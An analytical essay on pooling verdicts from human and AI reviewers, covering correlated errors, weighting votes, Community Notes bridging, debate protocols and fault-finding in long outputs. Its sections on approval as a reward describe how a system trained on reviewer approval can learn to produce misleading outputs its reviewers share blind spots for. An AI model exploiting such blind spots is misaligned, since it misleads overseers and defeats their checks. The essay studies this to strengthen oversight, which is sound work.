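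More capable models seem to share more of their errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that more accurate models are more likely to pick the same wrong answer when they both get a multiple-choice question wrong. Hossain and colleagues' three leading models were each right 91–93% of the time, but made the same mistake together 7.7 times as often as they would if their errors were independent. Faulty answer keys may account for some of this overlap. If 3% of the reference answers were wrong, faults in the key would account for more than a third of the apparent errors of a judge with an 8% error rate, and every other good judge would appear to make the same errors.

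A panel whose members make highly correlated errors can still be accurate. The majority vote of those three models was right on 93.3% of pairs, although they amounted to only 1.4 effective votes. A mixed panel of eleven models amounted to 3.8 effective votes but was right on 91.5%, because five of its members were much weaker.

### Suspicious unanimity

A shared error can also produce unanimous agreement, which looks like the strongest evidence a panel can give. Gunn and colleagues call it the "paradox of unanimity" when further agreement should make an observer less confident.

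Suppose half of all outputs are sound, and reviewers judge them independently with 80% accuracy. In one case in fifty, however, a shared problem, such as a forged source they all consult, makes every reviewer approve the output whether or not it is sound. One reviewer's approval raises the probability that the output is sound from 50% to 79%. Unanimous approval by four reviewers raises it to 95%, but by nine only to 88%, and by twenty only to 61%. Twenty independent reviewers with this accuracy would all approve a sound output only about 1% of the time, so when all twenty approve, a shared problem is the more likely explanation.

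Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, calculated how much disagreement to expect from an honest panel. Among twenty independent advisers who are each right 90% of the time, at least two will dissent in about 61% of cases, although the majority is almost certainly right. A panel that splits much less often than its accuracy implies may share errors, or may just be answering easy questions. The comparison therefore works only if the organiser knows roughly how hard the outputs are to check.

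Kohli's nine AI judges agreed unanimously on 319 items in the first collection, and 9.1% of those verdicts were wrong. Independent judges would have been unanimously wrong on about 0.02%. Unanimous verdicts were still more reliable than split ones, where the majority was right on only 63% of items.

### A taste shared by very many voters

Chatbot Arena, now called LMArena, is a website where visitors compare answers from two unnamed chatbots and vote for the one they prefer. Voters tend to favor longer and more heavily formatted answers for their style, and the site's very large number of votes has not removed this shared preference.

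Suppose two answers are equally accurate, and each voter has a 55% chance of preferring the longer one. The longer answer wins 55% of the time with one voter and almost every time with a thousand. More votes measure voters' preferences more precisely, but that precision is misleading if the organiser wants to know which answer is more accurate.

AI judges can share a bias towards longer answers. Yang and colleagues added harmless padding to answers and measured how much this affected the verdict. On a scale where 0 means no effect, the smallest Qwen3 model scored 0.55 and the MiniMax models about 0.13. A panel of such judges would not cancel the bias, because they all lean the same way.

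### When approval becomes the reward

Shared errors matter more when the verdicts also train the system. Suppose that 100 outputs from the earlier example include 60 that are sound, 20 with ordinary faults and 20 that are misleading. On average, a single reviewer would approve 48 of the sound outputs, 4 of those with ordinary faults and 14 of the misleading ones. A panel of nine would approve about 59 of the sound outputs, fewer than 1 of those with ordinary faults and 18 of the misleading ones.

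Faulty outputs make up 27% of what the single reviewer approves and 24% of what the panel approves, so the panel is slightly better. But 98% of the faulty outputs the panel approves are misleading, compared with 78% for the single reviewer. The panel approves 98% of sound outputs and 90% of misleading ones. A system rewarded for the panel's approval therefore has a strong incentive to avoid ordinary faults but very little to avoid misleading ones. If misleading outputs are easier to produce than sound ones, the system can come to produce more of them, even without trying to deceive anybody.

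If training raises the share of misleading outputs from 20% to 50% and the reviewers don't change, one reviewer scores 0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 30%, or 55%. The panel of nine scores 0.5 × 98.0% + 0.5 × 9.9%, or 54%, and a very large panel scores 50%. The panel loses its advantage once about 47% of outputs are misleading. A developer who tested the panel before training would have measured a gain of ten percentage points over one reviewer, which no longer exists after training.

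The move from 20% to half is an illustration, since nobody seems to have measured how quickly the share grows in practice. Bowkis and colleagues expect this effect in AI safety research. They add that AI systems that share training data and processes may make more correlated errors than human researchers do. Ten AI-written studies that all find a model safe could then share one mistake, and anyone who counted them as ten separate pieces of evidence would be overconfident. They think existing proposals for scalable oversight have no good way to combine such evidence.

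### Assuming a limit on human error

One could design a check that tolerates a certain number of shared errors instead of trying to remove them. Irving (2025) outlines such a check in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*. It applies to AI debate, in which two AI systems argue opposite sides before a judge. The debate breaks a large question into smaller ones, and people answer some of these. Irving assumes that people are wrong on at most a fraction ε of the questions, but that no one knows which ones.

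One debater, Alice, argues that a claim is true, and the other, Bob, tries to refute her. Bob may choose a rule that marks at most a fraction ε of questions, and may replace the human answer to any marked question with his own. If Alice's claim is false and would succeed only because people misjudge certain questions, Bob can mark those questions and supply the right answers, and her argument fails. With debaters of unlimited ability, Alice wins only if her argument holds up whichever ε-fraction Bob chooses. A rule covering every possible question would be too large to write down, so Irving suggests freezing a copy of Bob and asking it, question by question, whether to reject the human answer. Testing the copy on sampled questions would show whether it rejects too many.

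True claims can also lose under the protocol. Wei Dai, commenting on the post, pointed out that the questions relevant to one claim may be a tiny fraction of all questions. If the case for a bridge's safety depends on twelve human judgements out of millions of possible ones, Bob can rewrite all twelve and stay well within his limit. Alice would need an argument whose support is spread over far more questions.

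The value of ε also depends on which questions it covers. People might err on few of the questions they normally meet but on many of those that trained debaters put to them, and Irving warns that the two sets could be very different. Similarly, in the worked example, the same panel of nine is wrong on about 20% of outputs before training and 46% afterwards, so a limit based on the first figure would not hold after training.

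Wei Dai's main objection was that experiments cannot verify ε, because many of the questions one would want people to answer have no ground truth. Irving replied that teams with more expertise and time can sometimes give more accurate answers, which provides some information about ε if one also knows the distribution of questions, but that distribution is hard to know. Otherwise, developers could raise ε until the protocol starts to prevent useful work, then lower it a little. Irving concedes that this second option "isn't amazing". It would find the largest ε that still allows useful work, but people might err more often than that. Comparing ordinary reviewers with an expert team will tend to underestimate ε, because it misses every error the two groups share.

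### Reviewers who fail on different outputs

Here, a diverse panel is one whose members fail on different outputs. Suppose a panel of three has two reviewers from the worked example, each right on 80% of ordinary outputs and 30% of misleading ones. The third reviewer could be like them, with 70% accuracy overall. Or the third could be right on only 60% of ordinary outputs but 90% of misleading ones, which makes 66% overall. Either panel is right about 76% of the time, but the mixed panel catches 47% of the misleading outputs, while the uniform one catches 22%. If training then made half of all outputs misleading, the mixed panel would be right 65% of the time and the uniform one 56%.

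Hossain and colleagues found something similar when they added five weaker open models to a panel of six leading ones. The weaker models were right only 66% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.07 with those of the leading models. Adding them raised the majority vote's accuracy from 90.0% to 91.5% on one set of questions and from 67.3% to 71.3% on another.

Visible differences between reviewers do not reliably predict whether they will make different mistakes. In each of the three pairs of models with the most similar errors in Kohli's panel, the two models came from different developers. Keeping only the best model from each developer reduced the panel from 2.2 effective votes to 1.9. Among people, differences in age, sex or nationality will help only where they change what a reviewer knows or looks for. Five laypeople from five countries may still all accept the same wrong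 answer about hearsay. Russell and colleagues' five readers had similar backgrounds, but their mistakes largely cancelled out because they looked for different clues.

An organiser can test whether candidate reviewers share errors by giving them the same outputs with known faults and counting how often two of them miss the same fault. If the test leaves out misleading outputs, reviewers who would make the same mistakes on them may look independent.

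## Giving reviewers different weights

An organiser who has tested reviewers on known faults can use the results to decide how much each vote counts. This matters most when one reviewer is far better than the rest. Suppose an expert who is right 90% of the time joins four lay reviewers who are each right 60% of the time, and all five judge independently. The majority is right if the expert and at least two lay reviewers are right (0.9 × 0.821), or if the expert is wrong and at least three lay reviewers are right (0.1 × 0.475). The majority is therefore right 78.6% of the time, less often than the expert alone.

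### The best weights for independent reviewers

Suppose that sound and faulty outputs are equally common, and that a reviewer is right with probability *p* on both kinds. The reviewer's approval is then *p*/(1 − *p*) times as likely if the output is sound as if it is faulty, so it multiplies the odds that the output is sound by that amount. If the reviewers err independently, the organiser can multiply these factors together. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, in which each vote counts for

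*w* = ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)).

The organiser adds the weights of those who approve, subtracts the weights of those who object, and accepts the output if the total is positive. As *Consistency of weighted majority votes* (2013) recounts, Nitzan and Paroush showed in 1982 that this is the best possible rule when the votes are independent and the reviewers' accuracies are known.

The expert's weight is ln 9, or 2.20, and each lay reviewer's is ln 1.5, or 0.41. Four lay reviewers have a combined weight of 1.62, which is too little to outvote the expert, but six would have enough, at 2.43. The best rule for the panel of five is therefore to always follow the expert, which makes it right 90% of the time. With twenty lay reviewers, the panel would overrule the expert when at least six more of them disagreed with her than agreed, and it would be right 92.3% of the time.

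A reviewer who is right half the time has a weight of zero. When all reviewers are equally accurate, their weights are equal, so a plain majority vote is the best rule. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2025) also proves this for language models.

Flags and approvals may need different weights, even when they come from the same reviewer. In an earlier example, each reviewer caught 40% of faulty outputs and wrongly flagged 10% of sound ones. Each flag therefore adds ln(0.4/0.1), or 1.39, to the case against an output, while each approval adds only ln(0.9/0.6), or 0.41, to the case for it. If a quarter of outputs are faulty, the case for each output starts at ln 3, or 1.10. On a panel of five, two flags outweigh three approvals plus this starting value (2.77 against 2.31), but one flag does not outweigh four approvals plus the same value (1.39 against 2.72). Rejecting an output when at least two reviewers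 flag it gives the right verdict 85.5% of the time, compared with 82.3% for a majority vote.

If two reviewers share most of their errors, these weights count what is nearly one opinion twice.

### Confidence as a weight

Organisers seldom know each reviewer's accuracy and have to estimate it. The easiest way is to ask reviewers how sure they are. A reviewer who is 90% sure about one output gets a weight of 2.20 on it, but a weight of 0.41 on the next if they are only 60% sure.

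Bahrami and colleagues' *Optimally interacting minds* (2010) tested confidence sharing on a visual task. Two people each decided which of two brief displays contained a faint odd patch, and if they disagreed, they talked and gave a joint answer. Pairs did better than their better member when both people saw about equally well, but worse when their eyesight was very unequal.

The result fits a model in which the partners take each other's confidence at face value. Let *s*₁ and *s*₂ be their sensitivities, meaning how strong the real difference appears to each person relative to the noise in that person's perception. Adding their confidence adds the signals, while the independent noise grows only by a factor of √2. The pair's sensitivity is therefore (*s*₁ + *s*₂)/√2, which exceeds the better partner's only if the weaker partner has more than about 41% of the better one's sensitivity. For example,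 partners with sensitivities of 1 and 0.7 reach 1.20 together, but partners with 1 and 0.3 reach only 0.92. The much weaker partner does harm because they are just as confident as the stronger one but less reliable. If the pair weighted each partner's confidence by its reliability, it could reach √(*s*₁² + *s*₂²), which is never below the better partner's sensitivity.

Kurvers and colleagues (2016) found a similar requirement among doctors diagnosing breast and skin cancer. *Combining independent decisions increases diagnostic accuracy of reading lumbosacral radiographs* found that pooled readings of spine images beat the average reader, but beat the best reader only when the readers were about equally accurate.

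This condition is demanding for a pair that settles disagreements by following the more confident reviewer. If one reviewer is right 80% of the time and the other 75%, the better one is right in 57% of their disagreements, so the more confident one must be right in more than 57% of them. For the expert and a lay reviewer, the threshold is 86%.

Relying on the most confident reviewer can also lead a whole panel to the wrong answer. Koriat (2012) paired people without having them discuss the questions, and took the more confident person's answer to each one. This worked on questions that most people got right, but on questions that most people got wrong, the more confident answer was usually wrong too, and the method did worse than an individual.

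Suppose 70% of reviewers approve a misleading output and are on average 80% sure, while the other 30% object and are 70% sure. Weighting votes by confidence raises the approving side's share from 70% to 79%. The freelancers who checked GPT-4's answers became more confident in wrong answers as they researched, so weighting by confidence risks strengthening a wrong majority when people check AI work.

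### Test items and select crowds

Testing reviewers on outputs whose correct verdict the organiser already knows is a better way to measure their accuracy. Mixing these outputs in with the real work stops reviewers from making a special effort for the test.

But short tests give unreliable weights. A reviewer who is right 60% of the time has about a 5% chance of getting at least 16 out of 20 items right. A score of 16 gives a weight of 1.39, more than three times the correct weight for that reviewer. A perfect score gives an infinite weight, so one lucky reviewer would decide every vote. A common remedy is to add one imaginary right answer and one imaginary wrong answer to everyone's record, which turns 20 out of 20 into 21 out of 22 and gives a weight of 3.04.

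Another remedy is to use the test only to choose people. Mannes, Soll and Larrick (2014) recommend a "select crowd", a small group with the best past records whose answers all count equally. They studied estimates and forecasts rather than AI outputs, but the same arithmetic applies. Suppose five reviewers are right 75% of the time and ten others 55% of the time. A majority of all fifteen is right 82.9% of the time, and a majority of the best five 89.6%. Weighting all fifteen optimally would raise that to 89.8%, so dropping the weaker ten lowers accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points. The organiser needs only to find roughly the right five people, without knowing exactly how good each one is.

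Test items need known correct answers, which may not exist for new kinds of AI work. An organiser can plant bugs in a program, but only bugs that somebody has thought of, and reviewers who find those may still miss the faults that an AI system introduces by itself.

### Estimating accuracy from the votes alone

Dawid and Skene (1979) showed how to estimate reviewers' accuracy without an answer key. The method starts with provisional verdicts, such as the majority vote on each item. It estimates each reviewer's accuracy from how often they agree with those verdicts, then uses these estimates to weight the votes and work out new verdicts. It repeats both steps until nothing changes.

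The table shows a simplified version with five reviewers and eight outputs, where ✓ means "sound" and ✗ means "faulty".

| Output | A | B | C | D | E | Majority | Final verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ |
| 2 | ✗ | ✗ | ✓ | ✗ | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ |
| 3 | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| 4 | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| 5 | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ |
| 6 | ✗ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ |
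| 7 | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ |
| 8 | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ |

A, B and D each agree with the majority on six of the eight outputs, which gives them an accuracy of 75% and a weight of 1.10. C and E agree on five and get a weight of 0.51. The new vote changes only the verdict on output 6, which becomes faulty because A and B, who called it faulty, have a combined weight of 2.20 against 2.12 for the other three. A and B agree with the new verdicts on seven outputs (weight 1.95), D on five (0.51), and C and E on four (0). The next vote upholds the verdict on output 6 by 3.89 to 0.51 and changes no others, so the procedure stops.

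The full method keeps a probability for each output instead of a firm verdict, and it estimates each reviewer's detection and false alarm rates separately. *Who can we trust?*, by Qian, Sun and colleagues, applies a related idea to AI judges that compare pairs of texts. Its method estimates text quality and judge reliability from the comparisons alone, and it agreed with human judgements better than simple averaging did. The judges it rated as reliable also tended to be consistent, meaning that if they preferred text A to text B and B to C, they preferred A to C. But a judge can be consistent and still be wrong, for instance if it always prefers the longer text.

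The whole approach has the same weakness. A and B may have overturned the majority on output 6 because they are better reviewers or because they both misread the specification, and the table would look the same in either case. If most reviewers miss a certain kind of fault, the few who catch it will disagree with the verdicts and be given less weight. The method also only works when the same people judge many outputs, so it can't help a panel that meets once to check a single proof.

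### The surprisingly popular answer

*A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) proposes a rule that works on a single question and can select a minority answer. Each person answers the question and predicts how others will answer. The rule picks the answer that gets more votes than people predicted.

Their main example is whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people say yes, because it is a large, famous city in that state. Those who know the capital is Harrisburg say no, but expect most others to say yes. Respondents therefore predict a very high share of yes votes. The actual share is lower, so the rule picks "no".

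Weighting votes by confidence cannot replace the predictions, because two questions can have different correct answers and still draw the same votes, with the same confidence, from ideally rational people. Prelec and colleagues construct such a pair, and the averages in the fourth row follow from their figures.

| | Is Philadelphia the capital of Pennsylvania? | Is Columbia the capital of South Carolina? |
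|---|---|---|
| Share voting yes | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of yes voters | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of no voters | 83% | 83% |
| Average predicted share of yes votes | 81% | 42% |
| Surprisingly popular answer | No | Yes |
| Correct answer | No | Yes |

In the Philadelphia case, everybody knows that yes votes are common whether or not the city is the capital, so a two-thirds majority for yes is weak evidence. In the Columbia case, yes votes would be rare if the answer were no, so the same majority is strong evidence. This difference shows up in the predictions but not in the votes or the stated confidence.

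Across 490 real questions about state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and art prices, the rule made 21% fewer errors than majority voting. On the 290 questions where people also stated their confidence, it made 24% fewer errors than a confidence-weighted vote. Errors fell by 48% on state capitals but only 14% on general knowledge, where most predictions were close to an even split, which left the rule little to correct.

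The art prices are the closest parallel to checking AI work. Expensive works are rare, so people shown an unfamiliar one tend to guess low. An art professional had about a 30% chance of recognising that a $100,000 work was worth more than $30,000, but a majority of professionals did so only 10% of the time. Each person had already allowed for the rarity of expensive works, so the vote counted that rarity once per person. The rule corrected for this by accepting the high price when about 25% of people voted for it. Similarly, reviewers who know that an AI system is usually right may lean towards approving its work.

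No one in these studies checked AI outputs. The rule also depends on some members having better information and knowing that others lack it. In the hearsay case, if a panel of laypeople had all found nothing in favour of B, none would have voted for B, so the rule could not have chosen it. Reviewers facing a new kind of output may have no idea how others will vote, and if they all predict an even split, the rule gives the same answer as a majority vote. The rule is also poorly suited to a panel of five, because one person changing sides moves the vote by 20 percentage points.

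### Bridging between people who usually disagree

Community Notes, on the social network X (formerly Twitter), lets volunteers write short notes that add context to misleading posts. Other volunteers rate each note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. The raters are a large, open group who choose which notes to rate, so one political camp could easily outnumber another on any post. X therefore uses a rule called bridging, which favors notes approved by people who usually disagree with each other.

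Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, the feature's original name, describe the method. It predicts the rating that user *u* gives to note *n*, from 0 for unhelpful to 1 for helpful, as

*r̂* = *μ* + *i*ᵤ + *i*ₙ + *f*ᵤ*f*ₙ.

Here *μ* is the general tendency to rate notes as helpful, and *i*ᵤ is how lenient the user is. The factors *f*ᵤ and *f*ₙ place the user and the note on a scale of viewpoints, so their product is positive when the two are on the same side and negative when on opposite sides. The last term, the note intercept *i*ₙ, is the approval that leniency and shared viewpoint don't explain, and it serves as the note's score.

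The algorithm estimates viewpoints from the ratings alone, using matrix factorisation to find the values that best reproduce them. Users who rate the same notes in opposite ways end up at opposite ends of the scale. In practice, the scale follows political leaning quite closely.

Suppose eight raters on the left (*f*ᵤ = −1) and two on the right (*f*ᵤ = +1) rate two notes. All eight on the left find note X helpful, and neither rater on the right does. Six on the left and both on the right find note Y helpful. Each note has eight helpful ratings out of ten, so a vote cannot separate them. If *μ* is 0.3 and no rater is especially lenient, the formula needs an intercept of 0.2 and a factor of −0.5 to predict note X's average ratings of 1 on the left and 0 on the right. For note Y, the averages are 0.75 and 1, which require an intercept of 0.575 and a factor of 0.125. The published system requires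 an intercept of at least 0.40 to show a note, so it would show note Y and withhold note X.

The real calculation also penalises large values, and intercepts five times as heavily as factors, so the algorithm attributes approval to viewpoint where possible. After a first round of scoring, the 2022 version discarded raters who matched fewer than 66% of the provisional verdicts and then rescored the notes, much as the Dawid–Skene method would.

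Wojcik and colleagues compared bridging with an older rule that required 84% of ratings to be helpful. In a December 2021 survey, people who saw notes chosen by bridging were 41% less likely to agree with a misleading post than people who saw no note. Notes chosen by the older rule reduced agreement by 22%. The researchers also used this survey to select their algorithm, so the 41% figure probably overstates its effect. In a new survey the following April, the reduction with bridging was 26%, though the researchers included some notes that had scored too low for public display. They did not test the older rule again.

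### How well Community Notes works

Evidence on accuracy is favourable but narrow. A 2024 study in the medical journal *JAMA* found that 97% of the notes it examined on COVID-19 vaccines were entirely accurate. The figure may not hold for subjects with fewer authoritative sources to cite.

*Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) counted 437,396 notes between November 2022 and July 2024, of which X displayed 10.0%. Almost a third of the displayed notes later disappeared as more ratings came in. Many of the withheld notes were probably poor or unnecessary, so these figures don't show how many good notes X failed to display.

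Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, estimated this by running X's algorithm on simulated notes whose true helpfulness they had set. Even with honest raters, the algorithm withheld more than 40% of the helpful notes. It withheld only 1.3% in a smaller simulation where every rater rated every note, so the shortage of ratings probably causes much of the problem. The exact rates depend on the researchers' assumptions about notes and raters.

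Reaching agreement also takes time. *Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd* (2025) reports that notes that reached helpful status did so a median of 6.2 hours after being written, and that posts received their first helpful note after a median of 15.3 hours. Arora, Aouidef and Goel (2026), in *Community Notes Across Platforms*, cite a similar delay of 18.1 hours and compare it with the 6.25 hours in which a typical post gets half its reposts.

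The system also cannot mark a post as correct, because a note confirming that a post is accurate cannot reach helpful status (*Fact-check?*, 2026). A post without a note may therefore be true, or false and unexamined, or false with a good note still waiting for ratings. Someone checking AI work usually needs to tell these cases apart.

### People rating notes written by AI

Since September 2025, X has let AI systems write notes, while people still do all the rating. As a result, large numbers of people now routinely judge AI outputs, though they rate whether a note is helpful, which is not quite the same as whether it is correct.

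Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, ran their own AI writer for three months and compared its 1,614 published notes with 1,332 human notes on the same posts, using 108,169 ratings. Raters in the political centre and on the left scored the AI notes about 10 percentage points higher than the human notes, while raters on the right scored them only about 1 point higher. Raters could see which notes were AI-written, so their opinions of AI may have raised or lowered the scores.

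X nevertheless displayed a smaller share of the AI notes (13%) than of the human notes (18%). The AI writer could see a post only after enough users had asked for a note, so its notes tended to arrive later and received a median of 22 ratings, compared with 51 for human notes. When Li and Bakker rescored the notes using only people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes scored slightly but significantly higher than the human notes. The shares that would have qualified for display no longer differed significantly.

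X's own AI writer works on a larger scale. In *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (2026), Miller, Baxter and colleagues report that in June 2026 it wrote 41% of all proposed notes and 52% of those that X displayed, while using only 22% of the ratings. They run Community Notes, so they are assessing their own product. The AI writer uses fewer ratings partly by predicting which posts will get a helpful note, and partly by deleting its own notes when the first few ratings are poor.

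It also learned to write from earlier ratings, and other models discard drafts that raters seem unlikely to find helpful. Raters' approval has thus become the reward, which creates the risk described earlier that a system learns to produce errors its reviewers don't notice. Bridging keeps a note from succeeding by pleasing only one political side, so it removes errors shared within one side from the reward, but not errors that both sides make. The comparisons of AI and human notes all rely on ratings and don't check the notes against a ground truth, so they cannot show whether AI systems are learning to produce errors that raters miss.

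More AI writing also increases the need for raters. In *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes*, De, Slaughter and colleagues (2026) studied collaborative notes, which an AI system drafts and then revises in response to raters' suggestions. The revisions made the notes more helpful on average, but only 1.8% of collaborative notes reached helpful status, compared with 14.1% of other AI notes and 9.0% of human notes. Each revision counts as a new note and needs new ratings, but only 41% of the people who rated the first version came back to rate the second. The median collaborative note had 5 raters, compared with 23 for the median human note.

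This method would be hard to use for a panel checking new AI work, such as five engineers reviewing a program, because the panel has no history of rating the same things. The method uses that history to work out who tends to disagree with whom, and even the small 2022 system drew on 124,241 ratings from 3,261 people.

Even with enough ratings, bridging could fail on technical work, because reviewers might divide mainly by skill instead of politics. Suppose someone writes a note saying that line four of an AI-written proof divides by zero. Reviewers who can follow the algebra rate the note helpful, and those who can't rate it unhelpful. If the two groups have split this way before, the algorithm will treat the note as one camp's opinion and withhold it.

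## Searching for faults in long outputs

A note that line four of a proof divides by zero shouldn't need approval from people who usually disagree. If the note is right, the proof fails as written, even if ninety-nine other reviewers approved it.

Approval also means less when an output is long. Someone who approves a 200-page proof may have skimmed the page with the mistake, so their approval shows little more than that they found nothing wrong. When faults are hard to find but easy to confirm, a panel should pool the faults its members find instead of counting their verdicts.

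### When one find is enough

Let *q* be the chance that one reviewer finds a particular fault. If *n* reviewers search independently, they all miss it with probability (1 − *q*)ⁿ, so the chance that at least one of them finds it is

1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ.

| One reviewer | Three reviewers | Five reviewers | Ten reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 27% | 41% | 65% |
| 30% | 66% | 83% | 97% |
| 60% | 94% | 99% | over 99.9% |

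If five reviewers each had an independent 30% chance (*q*) of finding a fault, a majority of them would find it only 16% of the time. When reviewers pool their findings, each additional reviewer raises the chance of catching the fault, but by less each time. The second reviewer adds 21 percentage points and the fifth adds 7.

False alarms grow in the same way. If each reviewer wrongly flags 5% of sound outputs and every flag counts, three reviewers flag 14% of sound outputs and five flag 23%. Suppose five reviewers read 100 programs, ten of which contain one fault each. They find about eight of the ten faults but also flag about 20 of the 90 sound programs. Rejecting every flagged program would waste those 20 sound ones. But a flag on a specific line is usually quick to check, so the organiser can have someone confirm each flag before rejecting the program.

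The formula also assumes that every fault is equally hard to find. Suppose each reviewer has a 50% chance of finding each fault in one half of the faults and a 10% chance for each fault in the other half. The average is still 30%, but three reviewers now find 57% of the faults instead of 66%, and five find 69% instead of 83%. The reviewers keep finding the same easy faults and miss most of the hard ones.

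### Estimating the faults nobody found

When two people have searched the same output separately, comparing their lists gives a rough estimate of how many faults they both missed. Suppose one reviewer finds 12 faults in a program, another finds 10, and 6 are on both lists. The second reviewer found half of the first reviewer's 12. If the second reviewer finds half of all faults, the 10 on that list are half of the total, so the program contains about 20. Together the two reviewers have found 12 + 10 − 6 = 16, which leaves about 4 that neither found.

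If two reviewers find *n*₁ and *n*₂ faults, and *m* faults appear on both lists, the estimated total is *n*₁*n*₂/*m*. The mathematician George Pólya published this argument for two proofreaders in 1976. Ecologists use the same formula to estimate fish populations by tagging a catch, releasing it, and checking what share of the next catch has tags.

The estimate is too optimistic when some faults are hard for everyone to find. It relies on the second reviewer being as likely to find a fault the first one missed as a fault the first one found. But the faults the first reviewer found tend to be the easy ones, so the second reviewer's success with them overstates the chance of finding the rest.

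Suppose a program has 40 faults, and each reviewer has a 50% chance of finding each of 20 and a 10% chance of finding each of the other 20. On average, each reviewer finds 12 faults, and about 5 are on both lists. The formula then estimates a total of about 28 faults, with 9 still to be found, but 21 actually remain. In the extreme case, faults that neither reviewer could recognise don't affect the lists. If the program with an estimated 20 faults had 15 more such faults, the reviewers would still find 12 and 10, with 6 in common, but 19 faults would remain instead of 4.

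Other problems make the estimate too high. If one reviewer looks for security holes and the other for arithmetic mistakes, their lists will hardly overlap even if they have found nearly everything. False alarms also inflate the estimate, because they usually appear on only one list. If each list contained two false alarms that the other did not, the reviewers would have found 10 and 8 real faults, with 6 in common, and the estimated total would fall from 20 to about 13.

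Briand and colleagues (2000) tested several versions of such estimates on real software inspections, comparing each with the number of defects actually present in the documents. With too few inspectors, no version was accurate enough and some estimates were far too low. They recommended a version that allows for some defects being harder to find than others. That version helps with faults that people sometimes find, but no calculation from the lists can count the faults that everyone is bound to miss.

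### Reading everything or dividing it up

Three reviewers with an hour each could all read the whole output quickly, or each could read a third of it carefully. If they divide it, no one sees a fault that appears only when comparing parts read by different reviewers. For example, a program might measure a distance in metres in one file and treat it as feet in another.

The figures below are illustrative and assume that a quarter of the faults span sections.

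| How three reviewers spend their time | Faults within a section | Faults across sections | All faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone reads everything, *q* = 0.3 | 66% | 66% | 66% |
| Each reads a third, *q* = 0.6 | 60% | 0% | 45% |
| Each reads a third, *q* = 0.9 | 90% | 0% | 68% |

Here, dividing the work is better only if careful reading finds more than about 88% of the faults within a section. If no faults spanned sections, careful reading would need to find only 66%. Someone who simply read the same section three times would at best do about as well as three quick readers, and probably worse, because the same person tends to miss the same things. Dividing the work therefore makes most sense when slow reading finds faults that quick reading can't, such as a gap in a ten-page argument.

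Reviewers can also divide the work by type of fault, with everyone reading the whole output. Porter, Votta and Basili (1995) tested this with graduate students who inspected software requirements written by people. Students who followed instructions for finding one type of fault found about 35% more faults than those who used a general checklist or no set method. They were no worse at noticing other types. The general checklist was no better than having no set method.

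### Planted errors and working programmers

Medical journals have tested their reviewers by adding errors to papers, so the faults are known in advance. Godlee, Gale and Martyn (1998) took a paper that the *British Medical Journal* had accepted, added eight weaknesses, and sent it to 420 reviewers. The 221 who replied commented on an average of two weaknesses. Only 10% noted four or more, and 16% noted none.

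Much of the difference between these reviewers could have been luck. If every reviewer had a 25% chance of noticing each weakness, about 11% of them would notice four or more and 10% would notice none, which is not far from what happened.

Schroter and colleagues (2008) tested 607 of the same journal's reviewers on three papers, each with nine major and five minor errors. On average, they found 2.6 of the nine major errors in the first paper, 2.7 in the second and 3.0 in the third. Some reviewers received training between papers, but it had little effect.

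The average detection rates in these studies were between about 25% and 33%. If three reviewers each found 29% of the major errors independently, together they would find 64%. Neither study tested such panels, and some errors were easier to find than others. Schroter's reviewers most often found biased randomisation, a flawed method of assigning patients to treatments. More than 60% of the reviewers who rejected the papers noticed it, but fewer than 40% of the others did. The counts may understate the reviewers' ability, since someone who has found one fatal flaw has little reason to list the rest.

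A fault that invalidates an output can still be easy to miss. Baxt and colleagues (1998) sent reviewers a fictitious paper whose results did not support its conclusions, and 68% of the 203 who replied did not notice. Even if reviewers missed this fault independently of one another, all three members of a panel would miss it 31% of the time.

Evidence from programmers is less encouraging about larger panels. Porter, Siy, Toman and Votta (1997) randomly assigned one, two or four reviewers to inspect each piece of code during the development of a commercial product. The number of reviewers had no significant effect on how effectively they found defects. If each reviewer independently found 30% of the defects, four together would find 76%. The experiment should have detected a gain that large, but it could have missed a smaller one because the pieces of code differed from one another. Reviewers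 may also prepare less thoroughly when they know that three colleagues are reading the same code.

Rigby and Bird (2013) found that code review at companies and in open-source projects typically involved two reviewers. This shows what programmers consider worth the time, not how many reviewers would find the most faults. People wrote all of the papers and programs in these studies.

### Expert checks that missed faults

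In 1998 Thomas Hales announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which states that no arrangement of equal spheres is denser than the one grocers use to stack oranges. The *Annals of Mathematics* gave the proof, which combined hundreds of pages of argument with extensive computer calculations, to a panel of twelve referees. The Indian Express' *As AI solves complex maths problems, researchers ask* recounts that after years of work they could not certify the proof as a whole. They found no fatal mistake and said they were 99% certain it was correct, but they could not check all of the computer calculations.

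The referees' failure to find a mistake is stronger evidence that the proof is correct if they were likely to find any mistake it contained. Suppose the proof initially had an even chance of containing a fatal mistake. If each referee independently had a 30% chance of finding it, twelve searches that found nothing would reduce the chance of a mistake to about 1%. If each had only a 5% chance, the chance of a mistake would still be 35%. The search provided very little evidence about mistakes in calculations that nobody could check.

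Hales then led a project to check every step by computer, and it succeeded in 2014. The conjecture was true, but during the project he and his colleagues had published a list of corrections to the original proof.

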